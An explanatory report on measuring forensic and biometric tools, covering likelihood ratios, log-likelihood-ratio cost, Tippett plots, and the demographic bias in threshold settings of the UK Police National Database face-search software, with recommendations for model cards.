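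*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the two-year dataset had inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 per cent to 45.1. Correcting this changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because those rates do not depend on the base rate. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's central finding less than it affects Northpointe's preferred measure. Both sides also measured arrests rather than reoffending itself. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and this affects all the rates in the table.

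### What the card should always print

Mitchell and colleagues ask for the false positive, false negative, false discovery and false omission rates. For a forensic or medical tool, their format needs a place for inconclusive answers. It also needs to account for the mixture of cases in the test, because the false discovery and false omission rates depend on it.

The card should start with counts of each possible output, including "inconclusive" and "no result", for cases where the correct answer is yes and cases where it is no. Readers can apply any scoring rule to these counts. The card should then give the false positive rate, the false negative rate, and the share of inconclusive answers in each group.

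A model card should report PPV and the false omission rate at several base rates that users are likely to meet, along with the base rate of the test. In Baldwin and colleagues' study, a third of the sets came from the same gun, and 98 per cent of identifications were right. With the same error rates, the figure would be about 92 per cent if one comparison in ten involved the same gun, and 50 per cent if one in a hundred did. A card should not print the 98 per cent alone, because it depends partly on the share of same-gun sets that the study's designers chose.

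The card should repeat all of this for each group and condition. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024) found that the rates varied so much with the gun, the ammunition and the examiner that they advised against summarising the results with overall rates. Where base rates differ between groups, the card should also state whether the developer chose to keep the gap in PPV or the gap in error rates small, and who is harmed by the other gap.

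## Measuring tools that report a score or a likelihood ratio

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how strong the evidence is. If a voice-comparison tool reports a match whenever its score passes a threshold, a recording that barely passes gets the same answer as one that passes easily. Whoever sets the threshold also decides how much evidence is enough, a decision that belongs to the judge or jury in a trial. Many forensic tools therefore report a likelihood ratio instead, including DNA mixture programs, voice-comparison systems, and some tools for faces and fingermarks. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) applies this approach to the authorship of texts, and *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) applies it to people's activities as recorded by their phones.

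Suppose a recording contains a feature that the suspect's speech always has and that 1 in 200 other speakers shares. The suspect is 200 times as likely to produce the feature as a randomly chosen other speaker, so the likelihood ratio is 200. If half of other speakers had the feature, the ratio would be only 2, even though the voice in the recording would be just as similar to the suspect's.

The ratio therefore depends on who the "other speakers" are. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, ask practitioners to tell the court which *relevant population* they chose, meaning the group the unknown speaker would belong to if that speaker was not the suspect. The choice can change the ratio greatly. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for NIST, cite a worked example in which the same DNA data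 gave ratios from 4,143 down to 8. The highest came from assuming that the victim's DNA was in the mixture, and the lowest from asking whether the suspect's untested brother could have been the contributor instead.

A similarity score is different from a likelihood ratio. A user cannot tell from a face-comparison score of 0.80 how often two strangers would score as high. A developer can convert scores into likelihood ratios by fitting a statistical model to the scores of pairs already known to match or not match.

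### How the ratio combines with other evidence

In the previous section, a positive result multiplied the odds of a true match by 90. A likelihood ratio works in the same way:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that two items share a source before anyone considers the new evidence. Suppose a voice comparison gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If the caller could equally well have been the suspect or any of 10,000 other people, the prior odds are 1 to 10,000 and the posterior odds are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. If other evidence had made the prior odds even, the same ratio would raise the probability to 99.9 per cent. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that the expert supplies the ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds.

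People often misread a likelihood ratio of 1,000 as meaning that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely to be the source than not, or even to be guilty. This mistake, the *prosecutor's fallacy*, confuses the probability of the evidence given a proposition with the probability of the proposition given the evidence. Butler and colleagues repeat the standard illustration that a cow almost certainly has four legs, but an animal with four legs may not be a cow. An expert can avoid the fallacy by saying that the DNA results are a million times more probable *if* the suspect contributed than *if* an unknown person did.

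Even a correct probability that the suspect's DNA is present is not a probability of guilt. A bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can give similar likelihood ratios, but the suspect may have touched the switch days before the crime, or someone else may have carried the suspect's DNA to it.

Some statisticians object to the likelihood-ratio framework itself. Lund and Iyer, cited by Butler and colleagues, argue that the formula describes how one person should update their own beliefs and does not justify giving one person's ratio to another. Defenders reply that the expert only advises, and that jurors may accept, adapt or reject the figure. Since the ratio depends on the expert's assumptions, jurors can make that choice sensibly only if the expert states those assumptions.

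GAO found no standards for interpreting or communicating the likelihood ratios from DNA software, though the US Department of Justice adopted a verbal scale in 2018. The scale describes ratios from 100 to just under 10,000 as "moderate support" and those above a million as "very strong support". The cut-offs are arbitrary, so the verbal labels cannot replace the ratios.

### Discrimination and calibration

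A tool has good *discrimination* if it gives higher ratios to same-source pairs than to different-source pairs. It has good *calibration* if the size of its ratios matches the strength of the evidence. Multiplying every ratio by 1,000 would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but would grossly exaggerate the evidence.

An evaluator can check calibration by comparing how often the tool reports each ratio for same-source and different-source pairs. Suppose a test has 10,000 pairs of each kind, and the tool reports a ratio of about 100 for 2,000 same-source pairs. If the tool is well calibrated, it should also report about 100 for roughly 20 different-source pairs. If it does so for 200 different-source pairs, the reported ratio should have been about 10.

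A tool that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 is perfectly calibrated, because a ratio of 1 favors neither hypothesis, but it is useless for telling the hypotheses apart. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) warns that neither calibration nor discrimination alone shows whether a set of ratios is good.

Very large ratios are hard to check. Butler and colleagues quote an estimate that testing a ratio of a billion directly would take more than a billion comparisons with known non-contributors, unless the tester used a special sampling method. A simple partial check is that a well-calibrated tool gives ratios of *x* or more to at most 1 in *x* different-source pairs. This limit holds because such ratios are at least *x* times as probable for same-source pairs as for different-source pairs, and no probability can exceed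 1. In the DNA data from 31 laboratories described earlier, the limit would allow up to 2,825 of the 28.25 million non-contributor tests to exceed 10,000, and only 20 did. The data show no sign of exaggeration at that level, but a tool can pass this check and still be badly calibrated elsewhere.

### Tippett plots and misleading evidence

A *Tippett plot* shows every likelihood ratio from a test on one graph. The horizontal axis is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 100 appears at 2, a ratio of 1 at 0 and a ratio of one hundredth at −2. In Morrison and colleagues' version, one curve rises to the right and shows the proportion of same-source pairs with a ratio at or below each value. The other rises to the left and shows the proportion of different-source pairs with a ratio at or above each value.

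The heights of the curves at 0 give the two *rates of misleading evidence*, which are the share of same-source pairs with ratios below 1 and the share of different-source pairs with ratios above 1. These resemble the false negative and false positive rates of a yes-or-no tool.

The plot can also show poor calibration. If both curves are too far to the right, the tool's ratios are all too high. If the curves are too steep, the ratios are too close to 1 and understate the strength of the evidence. In a well-calibrated system, the curves cross near a log likelihood ratio of 0, and the better the system discriminates, the further apart and shallower they are.

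An expert can use the same graph to check the result in a case. If the test produced likelihood ratios between one thousandth and 100, Morrison and colleagues would regard a case result of 10,000 as suspicious. It could mean that the test recordings don't resemble those in the case, or that someone made a mistake.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Rates of misleading evidence treat a wrong ratio of 2 and a wrong ratio of 2 million alike. The *log-likelihood-ratio cost* (Cllr), which Brümmer and du Preez introduced in 2006 for speaker recognition, takes account of size:

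Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

With even prior odds, a ratio LR implies a probability of LR/(1 + LR) that the sources are the same. The cost of each answer is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the tool gave to the truth:

| Reported ratio | Cost if the source is the same | Cost if the sources differ |
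|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 6.66 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.46 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 6.66 | 0.01 |

A perfect tool has a Cllr of 0, and one that always reports 1 has a Cllr of 1. Here is an invented test with six pairs:

- Same-source ratios of 100, 10 and 0.5 cost 0.014, 0.138 and 1.585, with a mean of 0.579.
- Different-source ratios of 0.01, 0.1 and 20 cost 0.014, 0.138 and 4.392, with a mean of 1.515.
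- Cllr = (0.579 + 1.515)/2 = 1.05.

The tool's ratio favored the correct answer for four of the six pairs, but the tool had a worse Cllr than one that always reports 1. The main reason is the ratio of 20 it gave for a different-source pair. If that ratio had been 2, the rates of misleading evidence would have been the same, but the Cllr would have been 0.58.

An evaluator can split the Cllr into a part due to discrimination and a part due to calibration. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm replaces the ratios with the values that best fit the true answers, while keeping them in order. In the example, it merges 0.5, 10 and 20 into one block. The block holds two same-source pairs and one different-source pair, so each gets a ratio of 2. The other three pairs are on the correct side of the block, so they no longer add to the Cllr. The Cllr is now 0.46, which is the discrimination part, and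 the 0.59 removed is the calibration part. This tool's main fault is therefore the size of its ratios, which a developer could try to correct with a better calibration model fitted to separate data.

Opinions differ on what counts as a good Cllr. Morrison and colleagues argue that the only logically justified limit is 1, because any system below it gives useful information on average. They add that several weak, independent pieces of evidence can be strong together, so a court should not dismiss a system merely because its likelihood ratios are usually close to 1. But a Cllr below 1 does not guarantee good calibration, so they recommend that the expert also include a Tippett plot and check the plot for bias.

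van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, looked for a more informative benchmark in 136 publications. The best values on each dataset ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face comparison, so at least one published face system did worse than always reporting 1. They found no clear pattern that would define a good value, and called for public test sets on which researchers could compare systems directly. They also note that Cllr gives equal weight to evidence that wrongly supports either side, which may not suit a criminal court. A limit of 1 is a sensible minimum, but a laboratory choosing between two systems should compare them on the same data.

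### A voice-comparison system under case conditions

In *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*, Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022) tested voice-comparison software under the conditions of a real case. The case involved women with Australian accents who had phoned call centres from mobile phones. The unknown speaker's recordings varied in length and were in three audio formats.

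The team took high-quality recordings from a research database and ran them through software that imitated the telephone network and each format. They tested men first, so that they could change the system if it did badly without tuning it to the women's recordings. It did well, and they left it alone. For each condition, the women's test had 108 same-speaker comparisons and 11,556 different-speaker comparisons, all from 108 women. The table gives some of the Cllr values:

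| Speech from the unknown speaker | Women, GSM 06.10 | Women, G.729a | Women, G.723.1 | Men, GSM 06.10 | Men, G.729a | Men, G.723.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.374 | 0.451 | 0.456 | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.376 |
| 10 seconds | 0.251 | 0.349 | 0.238 | 0.241 | 0.156 | 0.253 |
| 30 seconds | 0.150 | 0.122 | 0.144 | 0.090 | 0.097 | 0.085 |
| 60 seconds | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.075 |
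| 90 seconds | 0.095 | 0.081 | 0.088 | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.054 |

The length of the recording mattered much more than the format. Cllr fell quickly as recordings lengthened to 30 seconds and barely improved after 60 seconds for men or 90 seconds for women. The Tippett plots for women with the G.729a format indicated good calibration at every length, but five seconds of speech could support likelihood ratios only in the hundreds. With 30 seconds or more, the test supported ratios in the thousands for the same-speaker hypothesis and in the tens of thousands against it.

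The system did better on men in 29 of the 30 combinations of length and format. Weber and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the training data, real differences between men's and women's voices, or the larger number of women in the test, which made similar voices more likely.

The same software had a Cllr of 0.208 on a public benchmark based on another case, with a noisy landline call and an interview in an echoing room. That equalled the best published result on the benchmark. Under the new case's conditions, the values were between 0.057 and 0.118 for men with 45 seconds of speech, the closest comparison. The new case's recordings were probably easier, since the software had not improved between the tests. A vendor could make one system look two or three times as good as another by choosing an easier test set.

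These results do not cover every call an investigator might submit, because the team excluded agitated speech and poor recordings from the case. The team also wrote both the software and the report, so this was not an external validation.

### DNA mixture software and NIST's review

Researchers have traditionally tested DNA programs with different measures. None of the DNA publications in van Lierop and colleagues' review reported a Cllr; they usually reported AUCs or rates of misleading evidence.

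Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, compared two programs, STRmix and EuroForMix, on 428 mixtures made with DNA from 22 people. They compared each mixture with its true contributors and with an equal number of non-contributors, which gave 1,257 comparisons of each kind. Like a black-box study, this needed no access to the programs' code, a subject of legal disputes. The percentages of misleading ratios were:

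| People in the mixture | Contributors below 1, STRmix | Contributors below 1, EuroForMix | Non-contributors above 1, STRmix | Non-contributors above 1, EuroForMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Three | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 9.3 |
| Four | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 31.9 |
| All | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 16.6 |

EuroForMix gave likelihood ratios above 1 to many more non-contributors than STRmix did, but most of these misleading ratios were small. The largest was 167, against 587 for STRmix. Riman and colleagues also used a EuroForMix setting that produces more such ratios than a more conservative alternative. The programs' AUCs did not differ significantly for mixtures of any size.

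Although the programs discriminated similarly well overall, they often disagreed about individual samples. For nearly 10 per cent of true contributors to two-person mixtures, one program's ratio was at least 1,000 times the other's. In two cases STRmix reported a ratio of 0 for a true contributor, which means the person could not have contributed. The cause was a single location in the DNA where the program's random search had not explored enough possibilities. After a longer run, both ratios exceeded a billion billion. A single ratio of 0 for a true contributor makes the Cllr infinite, so an evaluator who finds one should report and investigate it instead of quietly removing it.

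Butler and colleagues hoped to judge the reliability of DNA mixture interpretation from public data, but concluded that an overall assessment was not feasible. The main obstacle is that a DNA sample has no single true likelihood ratio. A test can show whether a ratio supports the true hypothesis and whether a set of ratios is well calibrated, but not that 50,000 was the correct ratio for one sample.

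The public data were also insufficient. The review found summaries of 20 laboratories' internal tests of DNA software, but these typically left out the individual likelihood ratios and the details needed to interpret them. Several laboratories offered to show NIST their data privately. The review team declined because outsiders would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

Most proficiency tests used simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. When one test included a four-person mixture with some DNA features missing, participants estimated that there were three to five contributors. Their ratios ranged from 100 to 10²⁸, and seven wrongly pointed away from a true contributor. Some of the spread arose because participants used different programs and propositions. In another study, three laboratories gave the same program identical input files and the same number of contributors,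 and more than 92 per cent of the ratios agreed within a factor of ten. Decisions made before the software runs may therefore cause much of the variation. Riman and colleagues gave both programs the true number of contributors, but *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence* points out that in casework an expert must always estimate it.

Tests with randomly chosen non-contributors also leave out relatives. In an FBI Laboratory study, *Assessing Adventitious Matches of Non-Donors Related to True Contributors*, Huffman and Moreno (2025) explain that a contributor's sibling, parent or child is more likely than an unrelated person to match a mixture by chance, and that the risk grows as more of the contributors are related to one another. A laboratory should test relatives as a separate, harder set.

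### What the metrics section should hold

For a tool that reports likelihood ratios, the metrics section of a model card should include:

- the two propositions and the relevant population;
- the number of same-source and different-source comparisons, and how many people they came from;
- a Tippett plot, the two rates of misleading evidence, and the largest misleading ratio in each direction;
- the Cllr and its discrimination and calibration parts;
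- the range of ratios that the test supports;
- the software settings and how much the ratio changes when the analyst runs the same sample again.

The developer should also publish the individual ratios. Butler and colleagues list 14 items that an independent reviewer of DNA software would want for each sample. They include the amount and condition of the DNA, the true number of contributors and the number the analyst assumed, whether the person of interest really contributed, and the resulting ratio. The DNA profiles themselves should be shared only if the people concerned explicitly consent.

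All these results need splitting by casework condition, because a tool can be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated in every condition. Return to the tool that reported a ratio of about 100 for 2,000 same-source pairs and 20 different-source pairs, and suppose that half of each kind of pair were clear recordings and half were noisy:

| Recordings | Same-source pairs given about 100 | Different-source pairs given about 100 | What the ratio is really worth |
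|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,600 of 5,000 | 4 of 5,000 | 400 |
| Noisy | 400 of 5,000 | 16 of 5,000 | 25 |
| All | 2,000 of 10,000 | 20 of 10,000 | 100 |

In a case with a noisy recording, the tool would exaggerate the evidence fourfold, and the overall figures would give no hint of it.

The developer should split voice results by length of speech, channel, noise and sex, and DNA results by the number of contributors, the amount of DNA from the person of interest, its degradation, and whether relatives are involved. A separate Tippett plot for every combination soon becomes unmanageable, so *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* uses Cllr as its main measure across many levels of image quality. A card could likewise report Cllr in a table and keep the plots for the conditions most common in casework.

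An expert can then look up the condition closest to the case. If no existing test is close enough and the expert cannot run a new one, Morrison and colleagues recommend not using the system for that case.

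## Setting the decision threshold

A court can weigh a likelihood ratio, but a police face search has to return either a list of candidates or no candidates. The software compares the probe image with every image in the reference database, gives each one a similarity score, and lists those that score above the threshold.

To see what a threshold does, a tester needs two kinds of search. In a *mated* search, the person in the probe image also has an image in the database. In a *non-mated* search they don't, so every candidate is wrong. Each kind has its own rate:

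- The *true positive identification rate* (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person.
- The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return anyone above the threshold.

Suppose a tester runs five mated searches and five non-mated searches. In the mated searches, the right person scores 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82 and 0.74. In the non-mated searches, the highest-scoring stranger scores 0.83, 0.76, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.60.

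| Threshold | Right person listed | TPIR, per cent | Stranger listed | FPIR, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 of 5 | 40 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 4 of 5 | 80 | 1 of 5 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 5 of 5 | 100 | 3 of 5 | 60 |

No threshold gets all ten searches right, because the stranger who scored 0.83 ranks above two of the people the tester was looking for. Moving the threshold only trades missed matches for false ones, but a better algorithm or clearer photographs might separate the strangers' scores from those of the people sought.

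Both rates are proportions of searches, not of candidates. A non-mated search that lists one stranger adds as much to the FPIR as one that lists 200, and a mated search counts as a success if the right person is on the list, no matter how many strangers are also on it. The FPIR therefore doesn't measure how many people a search brings to an investigator's attention.

### The test of the Police National Database software

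The Police National Database is an intelligence system that police forces across the UK share. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces use it for about 25,000 face searches a month. They compare stills from street cameras, phones, doorbells or social media with about 19 million custody images. The search software is Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5.

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test that version independently, and *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. NPL reused photographs collected in 2022 for Mansfield's study of two other police forces' software. They show 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, in custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures, ordinary digital photographs and selfies. NPL searched for these volunteers among about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000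 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 mated searches and 3,914 non-mated ones.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. That is close to perfect, but with no threshold every non-mated search returns strangers as well. These are the rates, in per cent, once NPL applied one:

| Threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, all | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, white | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, Black men |
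|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.04 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 2.4 | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 11.6 | 71.6 | 26.8 |

As the threshold drops, the number of false positives added for each additional person found rises steeply. For every 1,000 searches of each kind, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 55 more of the right people and adds 2 false positives. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 16 more people and adds 25 false positives, and lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 finds 5 more and adds 104.

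The balance also depends on the base rate, here the share of searches in which the person sought is in the database. If that share were 300 in 1,000, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 would find about 5 more people and return strangers in about 18 more of the other 700 searches.

### Which groups bear the errors

At a threshold of 0.80, the software found the right person about equally often in every ethnic group (98.7 to 99.4 per cent), and nearly all the inequality was in the false positives. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 5.5 per cent for Black volunteers, 4.0 per cent for Asian volunteers and 0.04 per cent for white volunteers. Among Black volunteers, it was 9.9 per cent for women and 0.4 per cent for men.

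Sex alone would have been a poor guide, because Black women account for most of women's higher FPIR (3.8 per cent, against 1.5 per cent for men). The rate for white women was 0.1 per cent, and Asian women had a lower rate than Asian men (3.0 against 5.3 per cent, a difference that chance could explain). The FPIR was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2 per cent) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1 per cent).

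Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive, but a different inequality appeared. The TPIR was 98 per cent for Asian volunteers, 91 per cent for white volunteers and 87 per cent for Black volunteers. Black men, who had hardly any false positives at 0.80, had the lowest TPIR of any group tested, at 83 per cent. An evaluator who had looked only at 0.80 would have concluded that the software was not particularly error-prone for Black men.

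These errors harm different people. When the software misses someone, it harms the investigation and the victim of the crime. NPL points out that when the software returns a stranger, it puts the person in the custody photograph at risk and doesn't affect the unknown person in the probe image. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so a high FPIR for Black women mainly puts other Black women under suspicion.

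Of the five thresholds, 0.85 looks like the best compromise on these photographs. The TPIR was between 96.8 and 99.2 per cent for all three ethnic groups, and NPL found no statistically significant differences in FPIR. The FPIR may still differ between groups, since Black women had the highest rate and the number of volunteers in each group limits how small a gap the test could detect.

Mansfield's earlier study had also found a bias against Black people at low thresholds, but he told MPs that he did not believe the police used such thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. People outside government and the police could not judge whether the Police National Database used a low threshold, because they did not know its setting.

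### The threshold that lasted a month

The Home Office had NPL's first findings long before it published them. According to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister Sarah Jones (2026), NPL shared them in March 2024 and ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024. NPL delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it that October, and the Home Office published it on 4 December.

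*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, cites documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates UK forces. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to the report. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads.

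According to the documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned possible matches from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 such searches to 3,500. The NPCC accepted that the change had reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex, but forces said that "a once effective tactic" had "returned results of limited benefit".

Investigators understandably objected to losing three-quarters of their results, but the published figures don't show how many of those results were correct matches. On NPL's photographs, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would have lost only about seven true matches in every hundred mated searches. If police images behaved the same way, most of the lost results would have been the wrong people, and removing them would have saved work.

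The results would probably be different for police images. NPL's volunteers had good pictures, with about 200 pixels between the eyes and no blur. A still from a shop camera may give a lower score even for the right person, so a high threshold could discard many true matches along with false ones. NPL notes that image quality can shift the scores for both matching and non-matching pairs, and that users may need to adjust the threshold.

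The 56 and 14 per cent figures don't settle the question, but the NPCC could have settled it by taking a few hundred searches that returned candidates at the old setting but none at the new one, following up the candidates with other evidence, and counting how many were the person sought. If it was one in two, the forces had a strong case for going back to the old setting, but if it was one in fifty, they were asking to keep many false leads for the sake of a few true ones.

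### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office's summary of the test did not include the threshold in use. The Home Office said the software would find a true match in over 99 per cent of searches at "the operational setting used by police". It also said the algorithm was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". Hanson (2026) repeated both points in *Biometrics*, another ministerial answer to Parliament. When Wilding and Boffey asked for the current threshold, the Home Office and the NPCC refused to disclose it.

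NPL measured a TPIR of 97.4 per cent at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0 per cent at 0.80, so a setting that finds over 99 per cent of true matches is probably about 0.80 or lower. At those settings the FPIR for Black women was at least 9.9 per cent. If that inference about the setting is right, the "limited set of circumstances" includes the system's ordinary working setting. NPL also measured the TPIR using clear photographs and a database about a hundredth the size of the real one, so the test gave the Home Office no basis for expecting 99 per cent in casework.

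The more substantial part of the reply described human review. A trained operator compares the images, an investigating officer checks them again, and both must treat a match as intelligence that needs supporting evidence. The Home Office added that police had reissued their training and guidance, and that it had bought a replacement algorithm.

Human review can remove false candidates, but NPL excluded it from the test, so the test did not measure how many it removes or whether it works equally well for every group. Reviewers may find wrong candidates hard to reject because the software picks the people in a very large database who most resemble the suspect. The software's choice may also sway them, as a computer's decision did in the experiment that GAO cites. Inspectors who visited forces in 2026 found that some investigators had acted on possible matches without making enough further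 enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches. That is some evidence that the checks worked, though nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. But POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, links this kind of search to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

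The ICO, which enforces data protection law, could not test any of these arguments. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the regulator had only just heard of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### Who the police search for

A group's share of the false matches depends on two things: how often a search for someone in that group goes wrong, and how many such searches the police make. NPL separated them by reweighting its non-mated searches. First it gave all six groups equal numbers of probe images. Then it matched the probe images to police arrest figures, as a rough stand-in for the people police look for. The table shows who came up as the top candidate at a threshold of 0.70, with shares of arrests calculated from the counts that NPL used:

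| Group | Share of arrests, per cent | Share of false top candidates, equal probes, per cent | Share of false top candidates, probes matching arrests, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7 | 20 | 4 |
| Asian men | 7.2 | 19 | 27 |
| Black women | 1.0 | 37 | 9 |
| Black men | 8.6 | 12 | 16 |
| White women | 13.3 | 8 | 14 |
| White men | 69.2 | 4 | 29 |

With equal numbers of probe images from each demographic group, Black women made up 37 per cent of the false candidates and white men 4 per cent. When the mix of probe images matched the demographics of arrests, Black women's share fell to 9 per cent and white men's rose to 29 per cent, with no change to the software. The chance that a non-mated search returned anyone also fell, from 34 to 13 per cent, because more of the searches were for white men, who had the lowest FPIR. NPL concluded that the make-up of the probe images can affect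 equitability more than algorithmic bias does.

That conclusion is correct but incomplete, and it means that a police force cannot work out whom its errors affect from a vendor's test alone. But the same figures show the bias clearly. White men make up 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the false candidates, while Black women make up 1 per cent of the arrests and 9 per cent of the false candidates. Each person in the database is affected by the number of searches that wrongly return their photograph, which depends on both the software and the searches the police choose to run.

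When NPL applied no threshold, each group's share of false candidates, with equal numbers of probe images, varied much less, from 13 per cent for white men to 20 per cent for Black women. Every search then returns somebody, so the groups can differ less. Applying a threshold increases the *relative* imbalance while reducing the number of false matches for every group. A developer who reported only these shares could make the setting with the most errors look the fairest.

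### Database size is a test setting

The FPIR depends on the size of the database, and NPL includes that size in its definition. A larger database contains more strangers, so at least one of them is more likely to score above the threshold.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. POST puts the Police National Database at over 16.5 million facial records, about 92 times as many as in the test. Imagine it as 92 separate databases of 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.85, a non-mated search of one of them has a 0.2 per cent chance of a false positive, and so a 99.8 per cent chance of coming back empty. If the 92 results were independent, the chance that all of them came back empty would be 0.998 multiplied by itself 92 times, or about 83 per cent. The FPIR would be the remaining 17 per cent:

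FPIR at 16.5 million = 1 − (1 − 0.002)^(16,500,000/180,000) ≈ 0.17

This is only an illustration. With the Home Office's figure of 19 million images, the answer would be 19 per cent, though there are stronger reasons than this difference to doubt the number.

The calculation gives every probe image the same 0.2 per cent risk, but some people have a more common type of face than others. Suppose instead that 2 per cent of faces each had a 10 per cent risk and the rest had none. The average in the test would still be 0.2 per cent. In the larger database, nearly all of the 2 per cent would produce a false positive and nobody else would, so the FPIR would level off at about 2 per cent. The true rate could lie anywhere between this figure and the calculated one, and a tester can find it only by searching larger databases.

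The groups would also grow by different amounts. NPL's database held 30,000 images each of white men and Black women. If the national database followed the arrest figures, it would hold about 11 million images of white men and 170,000 of Black women. Since most false candidates come from the same group as the probe image, searches for white men would gain far more potential lookalikes. The gap in error rates between the groups could therefore be narrower in the real database than in the test, even while the error rate rose for everyone.

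Police records allow a crude check on the independence assumption. At a threshold of 0.80, the same calculation raises the FPIR from 2.7 to 92 per cent, so nearly every search would return at least one stranger. But before the threshold went up in 2024, only 56 per cent of searches returned anyone, whether the match was right or wrong. If the police were then using a setting near 0.80, the calculation must overstate the problem, perhaps because poor stills get low scores against everyone. If they were using a higher setting, the claim of over 99 per cent is hard to reconcile with NPL's results. Publishing the setting would resolve the question.

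Database size also limits what a test with no false positives can prove. To keep the FPIR at 0.2 per cent in a database 92 times as large, an agency would need a threshold at which the smaller test gave a false positive only about once in 46,000 searches, and NPL ran 3,914. The absence of false positives at 0.90 is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that the national database would produce none at that setting. The evaluator should test at or near the real size, or at several sizes to measure the trend. If neither is possible, the evaluator should report the database size next to every FPIR and disclose any extrapolation.

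### What to put on the card

Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to state the decision threshold and the reason for it. If users can change the threshold, the developer should print a *sweep*, a table of both error rates at thresholds on either side of the setting in use. Each row should give results by group, because a group with few errors of either kind at one threshold may have the most missed matches at another, as Black men did in NPL's test.

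Different algorithms score matches on different scales. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that the replacement algorithm, from Idemia, made no errors on the same photographs at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981. A police force that upgrades its software therefore needs to test a range of thresholds again.

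The card also has to connect the sweep to actual practice. This is how far the public record went for the Police National Database after the December 2025 publication:

| Entry | Public information |
|---|---|
| Sweep by group | NPL's results from 0.70 to 0.90, for good photographs |
| Threshold in use | Withheld by the Home Office and the NPCC |
| Database size | 180,000 images in the test, 16.5 to 19 million in use |
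| Length of the candidate list | Up to 200 in the test; NPL notes that police lists may be shorter |
| Who sets the threshold | A chief constable, for all forces, on behalf of the NPCC |
| Reason | To balance equitability against finding true matches |

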